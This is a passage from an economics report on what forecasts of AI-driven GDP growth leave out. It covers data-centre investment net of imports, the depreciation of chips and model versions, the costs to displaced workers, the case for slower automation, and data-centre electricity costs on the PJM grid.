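For the first three quarters of 2025, Carpinelli and colleagues estimate contributions of about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points after subtracting imports, or roughly a fifth of all growth. Without that subtraction, the first-quarter figure was above 1 point. News reports often give much larger shares because they don't subtract imports. For example, James Knightley of the bank ING calculates that technology investment, before subtracting imports, was equal to 50.2 percent of growth in the year to the second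 quarter of 2026.

None of these estimates isolates AI well, because the official categories include ordinary software and office computers. The research group Epoch AI counts only computer spending above its 2015–2022 trend, which would understate AI's part if companies have cut back on other computers. The Federal Reserve economists' import adjustment is also incomplete, because computer hardware accounts for only about half of AI-related imports, according to research cited by Axios. The rest is goods such as cooling, networking and electrical equipment. Where these goods go into the data centres counted in the estimate, the true contribution is smaller.

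A more basic problem is that these contributions measure what companies spend to obtain AI, before it has raised anyone's productivity, so a forecaster who extrapolates the recent boost to growth is projecting that spending rather than AI's benefits. Some of the workers and materials involved would otherwise have produced something else. Carollo and colleagues find that prices of memory chips, other data-centre inputs and software have together risen enough to push up overall inflation, which suggests that data-centre construction is competing for scarce supplies.

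### How long a chip lasts

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, list the useful lives that companies assume for servers in their accounts. Microsoft, Alphabet and the cloud company CoreWeave assume six years, and Meta assumes five and a half. In 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of part of its server fleet to five years, citing the pace of progress in AI.

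Some investors and commentators think these lives are too long. Better chips keep coming out, and the heat from constant AI work may make old ones fail sooner. A company that spreads $30 billion of chips evenly over six years reports a cost of $5 billion a year. If the chips last only three years, the cost is $10 billion a year, and the company has overstated its early profits by $5 billion a year.

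Carpinelli and colleagues think some of this worry is overdone. Owners can move older chips to less demanding work, and chips may improve more slowly than they used to. At advertised rents, a rack also pays for itself in about a year, well before obsolescence matters. They acknowledge that this estimate leaves out idle time, discounts on long contracts and the cost of the software that runs a cloud service.

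The quick payback depends more on high rents than on durable chips. If a $3 million rack lasts three years instead of six, its depreciation rises from $0.5 million to $1 million a year, which is a small increase compared with rent of $6.6 million. The increase would matter much more if rents fell close to cost, as they would if the supply of computing caught up with demand. Falling rents are themselves a form of depreciation, because a chip is worth only what it can still earn. The dispute is therefore mostly about future rents, and today's prices can't settle it because they come from a period of shortage. Carpinelli and colleagues do accept the point that matters most for a long forecast, which is that over a long enough period data centres will raise net income by much less than gross income, because companies have to keep replacing the equipment.

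### Models that nobody has worn out

AI companies also invest in models, and training a leading one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A trained model is a file of numbers, so it can't wear out. It loses value only because customers find something better.

Zhang and colleagues measured how fast this happens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models from almost all companies by changing one setting. They reconstructed weekly sales from archived copies of OpenRouter's pages and from its data service. Their data cover 358 model versions from 41 companies between February 2024 and October 2026. Each update counts as a new version, even if the name stays the same. They multiplied the amount of text each version processed by its list price to get its revenue, and calculated its share of all paid revenue.

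The decline in each version's revenue share was measured from four weeks after launch, when customers had had time to adopt it. The median frontier version (one in the top tenth for capability when it appeared) lost half of its share in the next twelve weeks and three quarters in twenty. After a year it had about 4 percent of its starting share. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet held more than 80 percent of paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that within four weeks of its successor's release.

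Revenue fell by less than the 96 percent fall in share because the market was growing so quickly. Suppose a version earns $10 million a week in a market worth $100 million, and a year later it still earns $10 million but the market is worth $1.2 billion. Its share has fallen from 10 percent to 0.8 percent. A new version with a 10 percent share would now earn $120 million. Depreciation is the difference in value between old and new assets at the same date, so the old version has lost 92 percent of its value in this sense, although its owner's income is unchanged. Something close to this happened on OpenRouter, where revenue from the median frontier version still on sale after a year was only 8 percent lower. However, OpenRouter grew faster than the AI companies' own sales. If the market had grown only as fast as those sales, the same fall in share would mean a 67 to 78 percent fall in revenue.

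Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. The company's own later versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers stay with the same supplier, and price cuts explained almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues summarise the process in a formula:

rate of decline = buyers' sensitivity to capability × (1 − the version's own share) × rivals' yearly improvement

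They estimate a sensitivity of 2.74, an average share of 1.6 percent and an improvement of 1.03 units a year. Multiplying the sensitivity, the improvement and one minus the share gives 2.78, a continuous rate equivalent to losing 94 percent of value in a year. A separate calculation that uses neither the sensitivity nor the rate of improvement gives 92 percent. The formula also predicts that versions lose value fastest where buyers care most about capability. A frontier version's share halved in nine weeks in programming and in about seven months in role-play. The formula predicted a decline in translation too, but there was none.

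Official rates of depreciation are much lower, as are the rates implied by companies' accounts.

| Asset | Value lost in a year |
|---|---|
| Model version, measured by revenue share | 96% |
| Capability that a company carries into later models | 39–50% |
| Software, official US rates | 33–55% |
| Business research in the relevant industries, official US rates | 16–22% |
| Servers, from the lives in company accounts | 24–28% |

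The second row covers the data, methods and experience that a company keeps after training a model and uses in the next one. Zhang and colleagues use the speed at which rivals close a company's lead to estimate how fast this asset depreciates.

Fast depreciation means that most spending on versions replaces lost value. If the stock of versions grows at rate g and depreciates at rate δ, a company has to invest (g + δ) times the stock, of which only g times the stock is an addition. The net share is therefore g/(g + δ). A yearly loss of 96 percent is a continuous rate of 3.2, so with g between 0.5 and 1.0, the net share is between 0.5/3.7 and 1.0/4.2, or 14 to 24 percent. Zhang and colleagues therefore find that at least three quarters of the money spent on versions only makes up for obsolescence. The net share of all spending on model development is higher, because carried-forward capability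 lasts longer. The researchers estimate that this share was about two fifths for two leading companies in 2025 if half the spending built versions, but no company discloses the split.

These rates come from customers who can switch easily. OpenRouter's users are mostly software developers, and half of the classified traffic is programming, where versions lose value fastest. The data exclude large firms with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly. They also exclude the AI companies' own chatbots, where an old model may lose users even faster because the company changes the default for everyone. Only 28 frontier versions were still on sale after a year, so the estimates of where the lost share went are based on a small sample.

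The value a model version loses is also a poor measure of what society loses. When customers leave for a better model, the old owner's loss is partly a rival's gain, and the customers are better off. Zhang and colleagues find that the price of a given level of capability fell by 71 percent a year. For national NDP, the amounts are still tiny, and chips and data centres matter far more. Applying ordinary depreciation rates for software or research to the two companies' development spending would overstate their net investment in 2025 by at most $7.7 billion, less than 0.03 percent of US GDP.

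### The extreme scenario after depreciation

The 2030 scenarios of Korinek and colleagues apply the same 5 percent depreciation to chips as to buildings. Their extreme scenario shows how much this assumption can matter. If GDP on the no-AI path is 100, capital is 350, depreciation is 17.5 and NDP is 82.5. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 132.4 and the capital stock is larger by 197, or 56.3 percent. The table keeps these quantities fixed and changes only how fast the added capital loses value.

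| Yearly loss on the added capital | Total depreciation | NDP | NDP compared with the no-AI path |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 17.5 | 82.5 | – |
| 5% | 27.4 | 105.0 | 27% higher |
| 10% | 37.2 | 95.2 | 15% higher |
| 20% | 56.9 | 75.5 | 8% lower |

This is an illustration, not a corrected forecast. With these quantities, the whole gain in NDP disappears when the added capital loses about 16 percent of its value a year. A new data centre could lose slightly more, about 18 percent, if the racks, which are two thirds of its cost, lose 25 percent a year and everything else loses 5 percent. But the added capital in the scenario also includes longer-lived things such as warehouses. If data centres made up half of it, the average loss would be about 12 percent, and NDP would be 11 percent higher than without AI.

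One objection is that firms would not install so much capital if they expected it to lose value that fast. In the scenario, capital earns its owners 13.3 percent a year before depreciation of 5 percent, and 8.3 percent after it. If the equipment lost 20 percent of its value a year instead, its owners would lose 6.7 percent a year.

In the model used by Wachter and Wachter, firms install much less capital when it depreciates faster. A dollar of capital has to earn enough each year to cover its depreciation and the return that investors require, which Wachter and Wachter put at 15 percent. If depreciation rises from 5 to 20 percent, this yearly cost rises from 20 to 35 cents, and firms want only (20/35)^1.5, or 43 percent, as much capital. Output in the sector falls by just 24 percent, because firms give up the least productive equipment first.

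The 8 percent loss is therefore a sign of inconsistent assumptions, not a prediction that AI will make the economy poorer. A forecaster who learns that AI capital depreciates quickly should lower the forecasts of capital and GDP as well as subtract more depreciation. The net gain would still be smaller than 27 percent, but firms that foresaw the depreciation would not make investments that wiped out the gain.

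### When firms could still build too much

That reply assumes that firms foresee the depreciation and that an investment profitable for its owner also benefits the economy, and either assumption can be wrong. If companies expect six years of good rents and get three, they will have installed equipment they would not have chosen had they known, and the losses in the table become possible for a while.

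Wachter and Wachter calculate that the spending from 2024 to 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector has risen to about 2.7 times its earlier level. They caution that this shows what managers believe, not what has happened. In the late 1990s, companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers then needed. Unused fibre can still meet demand that arrives years later, but AI chips lose much of their value in that time.

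Firms can also build too much even if they judge the technology correctly. In a race where the winner takes most of the market, each company may invest as if it will win, although they can't all be right. Wachter and Wachter repeat their calculation for each company, assuming it expects to be the only survivor. The required rise in productivity then ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. Managers must therefore expect a large technological gain even if they are overconfident about their own company's chances. If some of the companies fail, however, less of the equipment will remain in use and GDP will be lower than the spending implies.

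Zhang and colleagues find the opposite problem, too little investment, in the market for models. A company that improves its model takes profit from its rivals, which encourages too much investment because that profit is no gain to society. Its customers also gain more than they pay, which encourages too little investment because the company ignores that extra gain. Under standard assumptions about pricing, the profit taken from rivals is worth 74 percent of the customers' extra gain, so companies invest too little overall. Other estimates of how customers respond to prices put the figure between 15 and 89 percent, and investment would be excessive only above 100 percent. The calculation covers improvements to models, not data centre construction, and mostly assumes that rivals do not change their plans in response. It does show that rapid obsolescence is not in itself evidence of waste.

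### Comparison with the computer boom

The computer boom of the 1990s also moved investment towards equipment that soon became obsolete. Yet American GDP and NDP grew at similar rates in that decade, according to the Bank of England paper on productivity and welfare.

AI could open a wider gap, because investment in it is already larger. The five technology companies' investment equals 2.4 percent of GDP in 2026, while telecommunications investment, the part of that boom for which Wachter and Wachter give a figure, peaked at about 1.5 percent in the late 1990s. If the companies' spending levels off at $1,090 billion a year, their depreciation will rise by about $800 billion between 2026 and 2036. That is 2.6 percent of 2026 GDP, enough to slow NDP growth by roughly 0.3 percentage points a year. This estimate is rough. It treats all the spending as American and all the capital as lasting no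 longer than chips, which makes it too high, but it also assumes that spending stops growing after 2027.

A drag of 0.3 points is about four times the yearly gain in Acemoglu's forecast and a little under half the gain in Aghion and Bunel's. Neither forecast assumes investment on this scale, and gains as small as those Acemoglu forecasts would not attract $1 trillion a year for long.

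## The cost of displaced workers

When AI takes over a job, the person who did it has to find another. The displacement cost includes the time spent searching and the loss of income if the new job pays less, as it often does. Income also moves from workers to the owners of firms, sometimes in much larger amounts, but that shift does not in itself make the economy poorer.

Take again the claims clerk who loses a $60,000 job to an AI system and spends a year out of work. Suppose that her next job pays $48,000 and, for simplicity, that the AI costs nothing to run.

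| | Clerk | Insurer's owners | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: new job at once, at the old pay | 0 | +$60,000 | +$60,000 |
| Year without work | −$60,000 | +$60,000 | 0 |
| Each later year | −$12,000 | +$60,000 | +$48,000 |

Like the idle year, the lasting loss makes the gain in GDP smaller than forecast. In later years the gain is $12,000 short because the clerk produces less in her new job than the forecaster assumed. GDP does not reflect the transfer from the clerk to the owners. Statisticians record that separately, when they divide national income between labour and capital. If a colleague keeps her job but accepts $5,000 less because AI has made clerks easier to replace, GDP does not change.

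Task-based forecasts in effect assume that displaced workers find new jobs immediately and at their old pay. The gains they forecast are therefore gross, because they don't subtract the cost of time out of work or any lasting loss of pay.

### Earnings after a layoff

The best-known evidence on lasting losses comes from Pennsylvania, where Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) found in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* that long-serving workers who left struggling firms went on to earn about 25 percent less per year than they otherwise would have. They combined official records of workers' quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986 with information about their employers. The working-paper version compared 9,568 people who left their firms between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed. All of them had been with their firms since at least 1974.

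The records did not show why people left, so the researchers looked separately at firms whose workforce had shrunk by more than 30 percent from its peak in the late 1970s. Most people who left those firms probably had not chosen to. Their earnings began to fall before they left, as the firms got into difficulty. The losses were large even for those who found work in similar firms, so changing industry was not the main cause. The workers had lost something tied to the old job, which could be knowledge of that firm's methods, a good match between person and post, or pay that rose with seniority or union membership. The reason matters little for a task-based forecast, because in each case the worker's time is worth less elsewhere than the old wage implied.

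Western Pennsylvania had double-digit unemployment in those years, which probably made the losses unusually large. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* used similar records from Connecticut and found losses of more than 30 percent at first and up to 15 percent after six years. On the other hand, Jacobson and colleagues included only people with some earnings in every calendar year, so their figure leaves out anyone who stopped working permanently.

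*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) uses US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to add up the earnings men lost over the twenty years after a mass layoff. The men had worked at a larger firm for at least three years before the layoff. Discounted at 5 percent a year, their average loss was 1.4 years of earlier earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent.

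These figures allow a rough estimate of the national cost. If AI pushed 5 percent of workers out of their jobs and labour earned 60 percent of GDP, the total loss would be about 4 percent of one year's GDP in good times (0.05 × 1.4 × 0.60) and 8 percent in bad times. The estimate is probably high, because people with short service have less to lose. It already includes earnings lost while out of work, so subtracting the output lost during unemployment would count that loss twice.

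### Lessons from trade

Studies of layoffs do not measure the benefits of whatever caused the layoffs. Economists who study trade have tried to measure both the benefits and the losses, because cheaper imports make a country richer but also push some of its workers out of their jobs.

Dix-Carneiro (2014), in *Trade Liberalization and Labor Market Dynamics*, estimated the cost to Brazilian workers of changing industry. The median cost was 1.4 to 2.7 times average annual wages, depending on the industry the worker entered. Workers who moved also lost much of the value of their experience. According to Microeconomic Insights' *The dynamics of labor market adjustment to trade liberalization*, a year of experience in construction was worth two to four times more in construction than in manufacturing. Women, older workers and less skilled workers faced the highest costs.

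Dix-Carneiro then simulated a cut in tariffs on high-technology goods. Workers took up to nine years to finish moving between industries, and the gains from trade were worth 11 to 26 percent less than if everyone had moved immediately. Delay alone can produce a loss of that size, because at 5 percent interest a gain that builds up evenly over nine years is worth about a fifth less than one that arrives in full at the start. The same delay would hardly affect a forecast of output in the tenth year, when most people would have settled into new work, but it would lower the total gain over the ten years.

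Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2018), in *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics*, found a smaller cost for the United States. They modelled the growth of Chinese imports between 2000 and 2007 across 22 industries in each of the 50 states, and calculated that it eliminated about 550,000 American manufacturing jobs but raised overall welfare by 0.2 percent. Slow adjustment reduced the gain by about 4.7 percent on average. Real wages fell at first in 47 percent of the model's local labour markets, but only about 4 percent of the markets were worse off in the long run.

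That average hides very different local results, and it depends on other industries hiring the workers manufacturers let go. In the model they do, and the share of people without work eventually falls. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2016), in *The China shock*, found that the places most exposed to Chinese imports actually recovered much more slowly. Wages and labour-force participation stayed low for at least ten years, unemployment stayed high, and the expected job gains in other industries had not yet appeared. Caliendo and colleagues respond that comparing places can show which ones did worse but not how the whole country did, because it would miss any gain from cheaper goods that every place shared. But a model that assumes other industries can absorb the workers is weak evidence that they did, so 4.7 percent may be too low.

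Job losses from trade are an imperfect guide to job losses from AI. Chinese competition hit a few industries concentrated in particular towns, where the loss of a factory also hurt shops and house prices. Office work is more widely spread, so AI is less likely to ruin a single town. But someone whose occupation is shrinking everywhere gains little by moving to another town.

AI could also affect far more people than Chinese imports did. In the substantial scenario for 2030 by Korinek and colleagues, cognitive employment falls by 3.9 percent, or about 4 million jobs. That is seven times the number of jobs that Caliendo and colleagues estimate were lost to Chinese imports. In the extreme scenario, it falls by 21.5 percent, or roughly 20 million jobs. These workers are better educated than most of those who lost factory jobs, but that may not help them change occupation. Korinek and colleagues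 report that only 10 percent of managers and professionals who find work after becoming unemployed move outside cognitive work, compared with 28 percent of sales and office workers.

The welfare gain from Chinese imports, at 0.2 percent, was also much smaller than the gains forecast for AI, which run to several percent of output or more. A similar loss per worker could therefore offset a much smaller share of the gains from AI, unless the number of displaced workers rises in proportion to the gains. The Brazilian range of 11 to 26 percent is a reasonable first guess at how much to deduct from a forecast that assumes instant adjustment, but it would be too much to deduct from one that already includes unemployment.

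### Job loss in a scenario model

Some economic models of AI offer only extreme assumptions about whether workers can move from automated tasks to other tasks. *GATE (2025)*, which simulates automation and growth, assumes by default that they move without friction. Users can instead assume that none of them move.

Korinek and colleagues model workers' moves between occupations, with wages that adjust slowly and layoffs in the meantime. In the standard version, the wage for cognitive work moves halfway each year toward the level at which all cognitive workers would have jobs. Other occupations need more workers but advertise only part of their vacancies each month. In the modest scenario, a cognitive worker's job search in other occupations is 17 percent as effective as a search within cognitive work, as in the recent past, and in the extreme scenario it is 4 percent as effective.

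How fast wages fall determines whether displaced workers lose mainly through lower pay or through unemployment, as the results for the extreme scenario show.

| Share of the wage gap closed each year | Cognitive wage compared with no AI | Unemployment among cognitive workers | GDP compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, at once | −42.2% | 2.6% | +36.6% |
| Half | −11.5% | 17.9% | +32.4% |
| A quarter | −2.9% | 21.7% | +30.5% |
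| A tenth | +2.8% | 24.0% | +29.2% |

GDP is highest in the first row, where nearly all cognitive workers have jobs but earn 42 percent less than they would have without AI. Most of what they lose goes to other people, and GDP does not record such transfers. In the last row, cognitive workers with jobs keep their pay, but almost a quarter of all cognitive workers produce nothing. A forecaster who looked only at GDP would prefer the first outcome, although cognitive workers do badly in both.

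The model leaves out displaced workers' lasting loss of earnings. A worker who moves to the other group immediately earns that group's wage, as if a dismissed analyst could do an electrician's work as well as an experienced electrician. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this omission and cite evidence that people who lose their jobs and find new ones earn 10 to 20 percent less.

This omission has little effect on the model's total for 2030. In the substantial scenario, a net of fewer than 2 percent of workers have moved from cognitive work to other jobs by then. If each of them produced 20 percent less than the model assumes, GDP would be about 0.2 percent lower, compared with a gain of 8.3 percent. In the extreme scenario, about 5 percent of the labour force has moved, and the same correction lowers GDP by less than 1 percent. The correction is small partly because most of the displaced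 workers are still unemployed in 2030, and the model already counts them as producing nothing. The loss would grow later, as they found jobs in which they had little experience.

### The cost of compensation

In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, and almost all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Total pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31 percent, while total pay in other occupations rises by nearly as many dollars. Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined.

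They also describe a less favourable case, in which AI is as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario but replaces workers as often as in the extreme one and creates no new tasks for them. Capital is scarce, so its owners capture more of the benefit. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, while total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. Full compensation would require a transfer equal to 84 percent of the GDP gain.

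The GDP gain already subtracts what cognitive workers lose, so other people's incomes rise by more than the whole GDP gain, not by only 16 percent of it. The table sets GDP without AI at 100.

| | Extreme scenario | Less favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in GDP | 32.4 | 7.2 |
| Loss of cognitive workers' income | 11.6 | 6.0 |
| Gain to everyone else before compensation | 44.0 | 13.2 |
| Gain to everyone else after compensation | 32.4 | 7.2 |
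| Share of their gain that they give up | 26% | 46% |

After compensation, everyone else keeps an amount equal to the whole GDP gain. Owners of capital still have to pay for depreciation out of their share, another 9.9 in the extreme scenario. The transfer may be larger than necessary, because it replaces lost pay in cognitive occupations even for people who have found work elsewhere.

It is less certain that a government could collect the money. Winners would have to give up nearly half of their gain in the less favourable case, and a tax on capital income would discourage some of the investment that produces the gain. Korinek and colleagues say that transfers on this scale in response to new technology have no precedent, and that compensation mostly did not happen on its own after the surge in Chinese imports. A forecast could therefore be right that the economy will gain enough to compensate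 the losers, even if they are never compensated.

### The argument that firms automate too fast

If displacement costs rise with the speed of change, firms could adopt AI faster than is good for the economy. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, give a reason that doesn't depend on a preference for equality. Suppose a worker earns $30,000 after losing her job but expects to earn $50,000 in five years. She would like to borrow against her later income, but banks will not lend to her. An extra dollar now might be worth $1.30 of next year's money to her, while a firm that discounts at an interest rate of 5 percent values it at $1.05. The firm therefore gives too little weight to the years in which automation hurts her most. Slower automation would raise her income in those years but reduce output somewhat later, and she could gain more than others lose.

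To estimate the size of the effect, Beraja and Zorzi fitted a model to the US economy, including changes in wages by occupation since 1980. The best policy in the model is a temporary tax on automation that starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. The tax increases the time needed to complete half of the automation from 16 to 22 years. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption, other workers lose 0.19 percent, and later generations lose 0.08 percent. The overall gain is 0.20 percent. In their 2022 working paper, they estimated an overall gain of 4 percent, so the result is clearly sensitive to how they build the model.

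Their case for delay also depends on the government being unable to lend or give workers enough money. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements worth about $20,000 per automated worker would help those workers as much as the tax does. They point out that this would cost far more than the United States budgets for its programme for workers hurt by trade.

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, looks instead at the limited number of places in retraining. If twice as many people lose their jobs in a year, colleges can't immediately train twice as many. Queues lengthen, and some people stop looking for work and retire or claim disability benefits. In his model, AI eventually automates the same amount of work whether firms adopt it slowly or quickly, but 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good when the main phase of adoption takes 14.6 years, compared with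 26 percent when it takes 4.4 years. One more displaced worker at the busiest point of the slower path costs the other people in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, and no firm takes this into account when it decides whom to lay off.

Faster adoption also brings the benefits forward. Levy Yeyati calculates that faster adoption is worthwhile for market output only if AI eventually raises labour productivity by more than 12.0 percent. The threshold is 7.2 percent for welfare, which gives some value to the free time of people who stop working. Both thresholds apply to the gain after subtracting the costs of the AI, complementary capital and reorganisation, so a headline GDP gain of 12 percent would not be enough to meet the market output threshold.

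His figures imply that AI eventually automates about 35 percent of the work people do, so the thresholds do not apply to forecasts of much smaller change. The closest comparison is the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which AI automates 27 percent of the work by 2030. TFP, which leaves out the effect of added capital, rises by 13.4 percent in that scenario, just above the threshold for market output. On these numbers, rapid adoption produces a net gain, but losses from displacement offset most of the benefit of having AI sooner.

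*The AI Layoff Trap (2026)* argues that firms also ignore the effect of layoffs on their customers. A firm that dismisses workers saves all of their wages but bears only a small part of the lost sales, because those workers would have spent their money at many firms. Each firm therefore automates more than is good for firms as a group. This hurts both workers and owners, so the loss is a real cost and not a transfer. However, the basic model assumes that owners spend none of their extra profits on the industry's products. If they spend or invest the money, as technology companies are now doing with data centres, much of the missing demand returns, although not necessarily to the same firms. Korinek and colleagues leave this effect out of their scenarios.

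One argument against slowing adoption is that it would delay the gains. If AI would raise GDP by 8.3 percent, a one-year delay forgoes 8.3 percent of a year's GDP, twice the earlier estimate of the loss from pushing 5 percent of workers out of their jobs in good times. Slower adoption would also only postpone some of the displacement. Workers can gain overall even when the costs of changing industry are high. *Trade Shocks and Labor Adjustment* estimated high costs of this kind, yet found in simulations that freer trade left people better off over their lifetimes. Many people change jobs anyway for personal reasons, which spreads the benefits.

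More direct policies could address the same problems. Loans or income support would help workers who cannot borrow, and more training places would shorten the queues. In Dix-Carneiro's simulations, subsidising workers to move out of declining industries generally did better than retraining them. A tax on automation also requires officials to distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them, which is difficult when one system does both. The argument for delay is strongest if AI spreads within a few years and governments fail to help displaced workers directly.

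### Jobs in late 2026

AI has displaced few workers so far. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve judge that its effects on the labour market are small and mixed, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers and to those in a few narrow occupations.

In October 2026, the Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs estimated that employment in the industries most exposed to AI had run about 10,000 jobs below its long-term trend over three months. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that hiring for AI-related construction roughly offset this shortfall. But a dismissed analyst is unlikely to take one of those construction jobs, so some workers can lose out even when the net change in employment is near zero.

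Companies' announcements suggest a larger effect. By the end of September, US employers had cited AI as the reason for 120,136 planned job cuts that year, about 21 percent of all announced cuts and more than for any other reason. These figures rely on employers' stated reasons, and an employer may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales or excessive hiring. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, said the effect was not visible in the employment data.

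The information industry, which includes software publishing and telecommunications, looks more like a case of displacement. Its output rose by 35 percent between the end of 2022 and the second quarter of 2026, while its employment fell by 10 percent. But employment began to fall in 2022, when interest rates were rising, and after companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Goldman Sachs also found weaker job growth and higher unemployment in the non-manufacturing industries that use AI most, though this correlation does not show that AI was the cause.

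Income also appears to be shifting from workers to owners. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports that labour's share of US income fell to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026. That share had been declining for decades before generative AI, so it is unclear how much AI contributed to the record low.

All these figures come from a growing economy. Briggs notes that job losses from automation have historically been concentrated in downturns, when companies have more reason to cut staff. If AI follows that pattern, many of its layoffs will come when unemployment is high. Davis and von Wachter found that losing a job at such times cost workers twice as much as losing one when unemployment was low.

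## Energy spending and climate damage

AI's electricity use imposes costs on AI firms and on many people who don't use AI. These costs include the power that AI firms buy, higher electricity prices for other users, new power plants and grid lines, and damage from emissions. GDP treats each cost differently, and a forecast based on time saved on tasks omits all of them unless the forecaster subtracts them.

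| Part of the cost | What measured GDP does with it |
|---|---|
| Power that AI firms buy | Subtracts it as an input |
| Higher prices for other users | Falls only if these users produce less |
| New plants and grid lines | Counts them as investment; NDP then subtracts depreciation |
| Damage from emissions | Falls only where warming harms production, mostly decades later |

### The power bill

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than a year earlier, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 percent, the report says. Data centres accounted for 1.7 percent of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide that year, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. The agency expects them to use 950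 TWh in 2030, or about 3 percent of the world total. It has hardly changed this projection since 2025, because shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections have held back construction even as investment has boomed.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023 and would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) cite these figures, among other estimates, in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*. The 2028 range is wide partly because efficiency and use are both changing quickly. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but that making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than answering a simple question.

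At an illustrative price of 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the world's data centres would pay about $95 billion for power in 2030. In the United States, the top of the laboratory's range is 404 TWh above the 2023 level. At the same price, that extra power would cost $40 billion a year, or 0.13 percent of a GDP of $31 trillion. Acemoglu's ten-year gain of 0.66 percent would be worth about $205 billion in an economy of that size, and Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent would be worth $2.1 trillion. The extra power would therefore cost a fifth of the smaller gain but only 2 percent of the larger one. A fifth is probably an overestimate, because firms would not build so many data centres for gains as small as Acemoglu's, and some of the growth in data centres has nothing to do with AI.

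An analyst who has already subtracted what users pay for AI should not also subtract the power bill, because vendors have to recover it through their prices. Electricity is a modest part of vendors' costs. Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Power Hungry*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, that electricity made up 13 to 15 percent of costs at companies that only operate data centres. At large technology companies that also develop AI, the share doubled between 2019 and 2023, to 1.6 percent.

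### Other people's electricity bills

The clearest evidence on prices comes from PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people from the US mid-Atlantic coast to the Midwest. PJM holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available in a future year, and customers pay for this capacity on top of the electricity they use. PJM's independent market monitor calculates that data centres added $6.3 billion to the cost of the latest auction. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that data centres account for nearly half of the $63.6 billion total over the last four auctions. *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable* (Chilsen, 2026) gives the Citizens Utility Board's figure for their share, $29.4 billion. That is about $110 a year for each person in the region, though businesses pay some of it.

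Howland (2026) reports in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* that PJM's total wholesale costs, which include capacity, rose by 46 percent to $56.7 billion in the first part of 2026, and that the monitor attributed 9 percent of the total, about $5 billion, to data centres. The total rose by about $18 billion, so data centres can account for less than a third of the increase.

Some analysts blame the auction more than the data centres. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, rebuilt PJM's planning model and estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on the data-centre industry. The two explanations overlap, because a badly designed auction can make prices rise more for the same increase in demand.

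When data centres push up electricity prices, most of what other users lose is a transfer to the owners of power plants. Suppose a region uses 100 million megawatt-hours a year at $40 each. Data centres then buy another 10 million, which raises the price to $44. Other users cut back to 98 million and pay $392 million more for the power they still use, which goes to the plant owners. The real cost of supplying the data centres is the cost of generating 8 million extra megawatt-hours plus the value of the 2 million that other users give up. At an average of $42 per megawatt-hour, this comes to $420 million, while the data centres pay $440 million.

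In this example, subtracting the data centres' own energy bill already covers the real cost, so it would be a mistake to subtract other users' higher bills too. Households are still worse off, as displaced workers can be when the owners of firms gain. If the power plants have foreign owners, the region's income also falls.

The example fails if data centres don't pay for all the equipment they need. A new transmission line may serve one data centre while every customer in the region pays for it. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* that consumer advocates from five states complained in July 2026 that an order by federal regulators did not address who should pay for such upgrades. PJM has since proposed that, from June 2027, large new users without their own supply should lose power first when the grid is short. PJM would then not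 buy capacity for them at everyone's expense. In November, state advocates and the market monitor urged PJM to delay its December auction until it removed data centres from the demand forecast, as Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*.

The IEA notes that data centres can lower everyone's electricity price where a grid has spare capacity, because a large and steady customer spreads the fixed cost of plants and lines over more electricity. The PJM grid, however, had little spare capacity.

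### New plants and grid lines

A data centre can open within two to three years, but the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* says that expanding the wider energy system takes longer. Some American developers therefore plan to burn gas on site. The IEA calculates that supplying a data centre reliably this way requires 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the site's demand, because turbines need backup and the load varies. GDP counts the extra turbines as investment, although they make the supply reliable rather than add computing.

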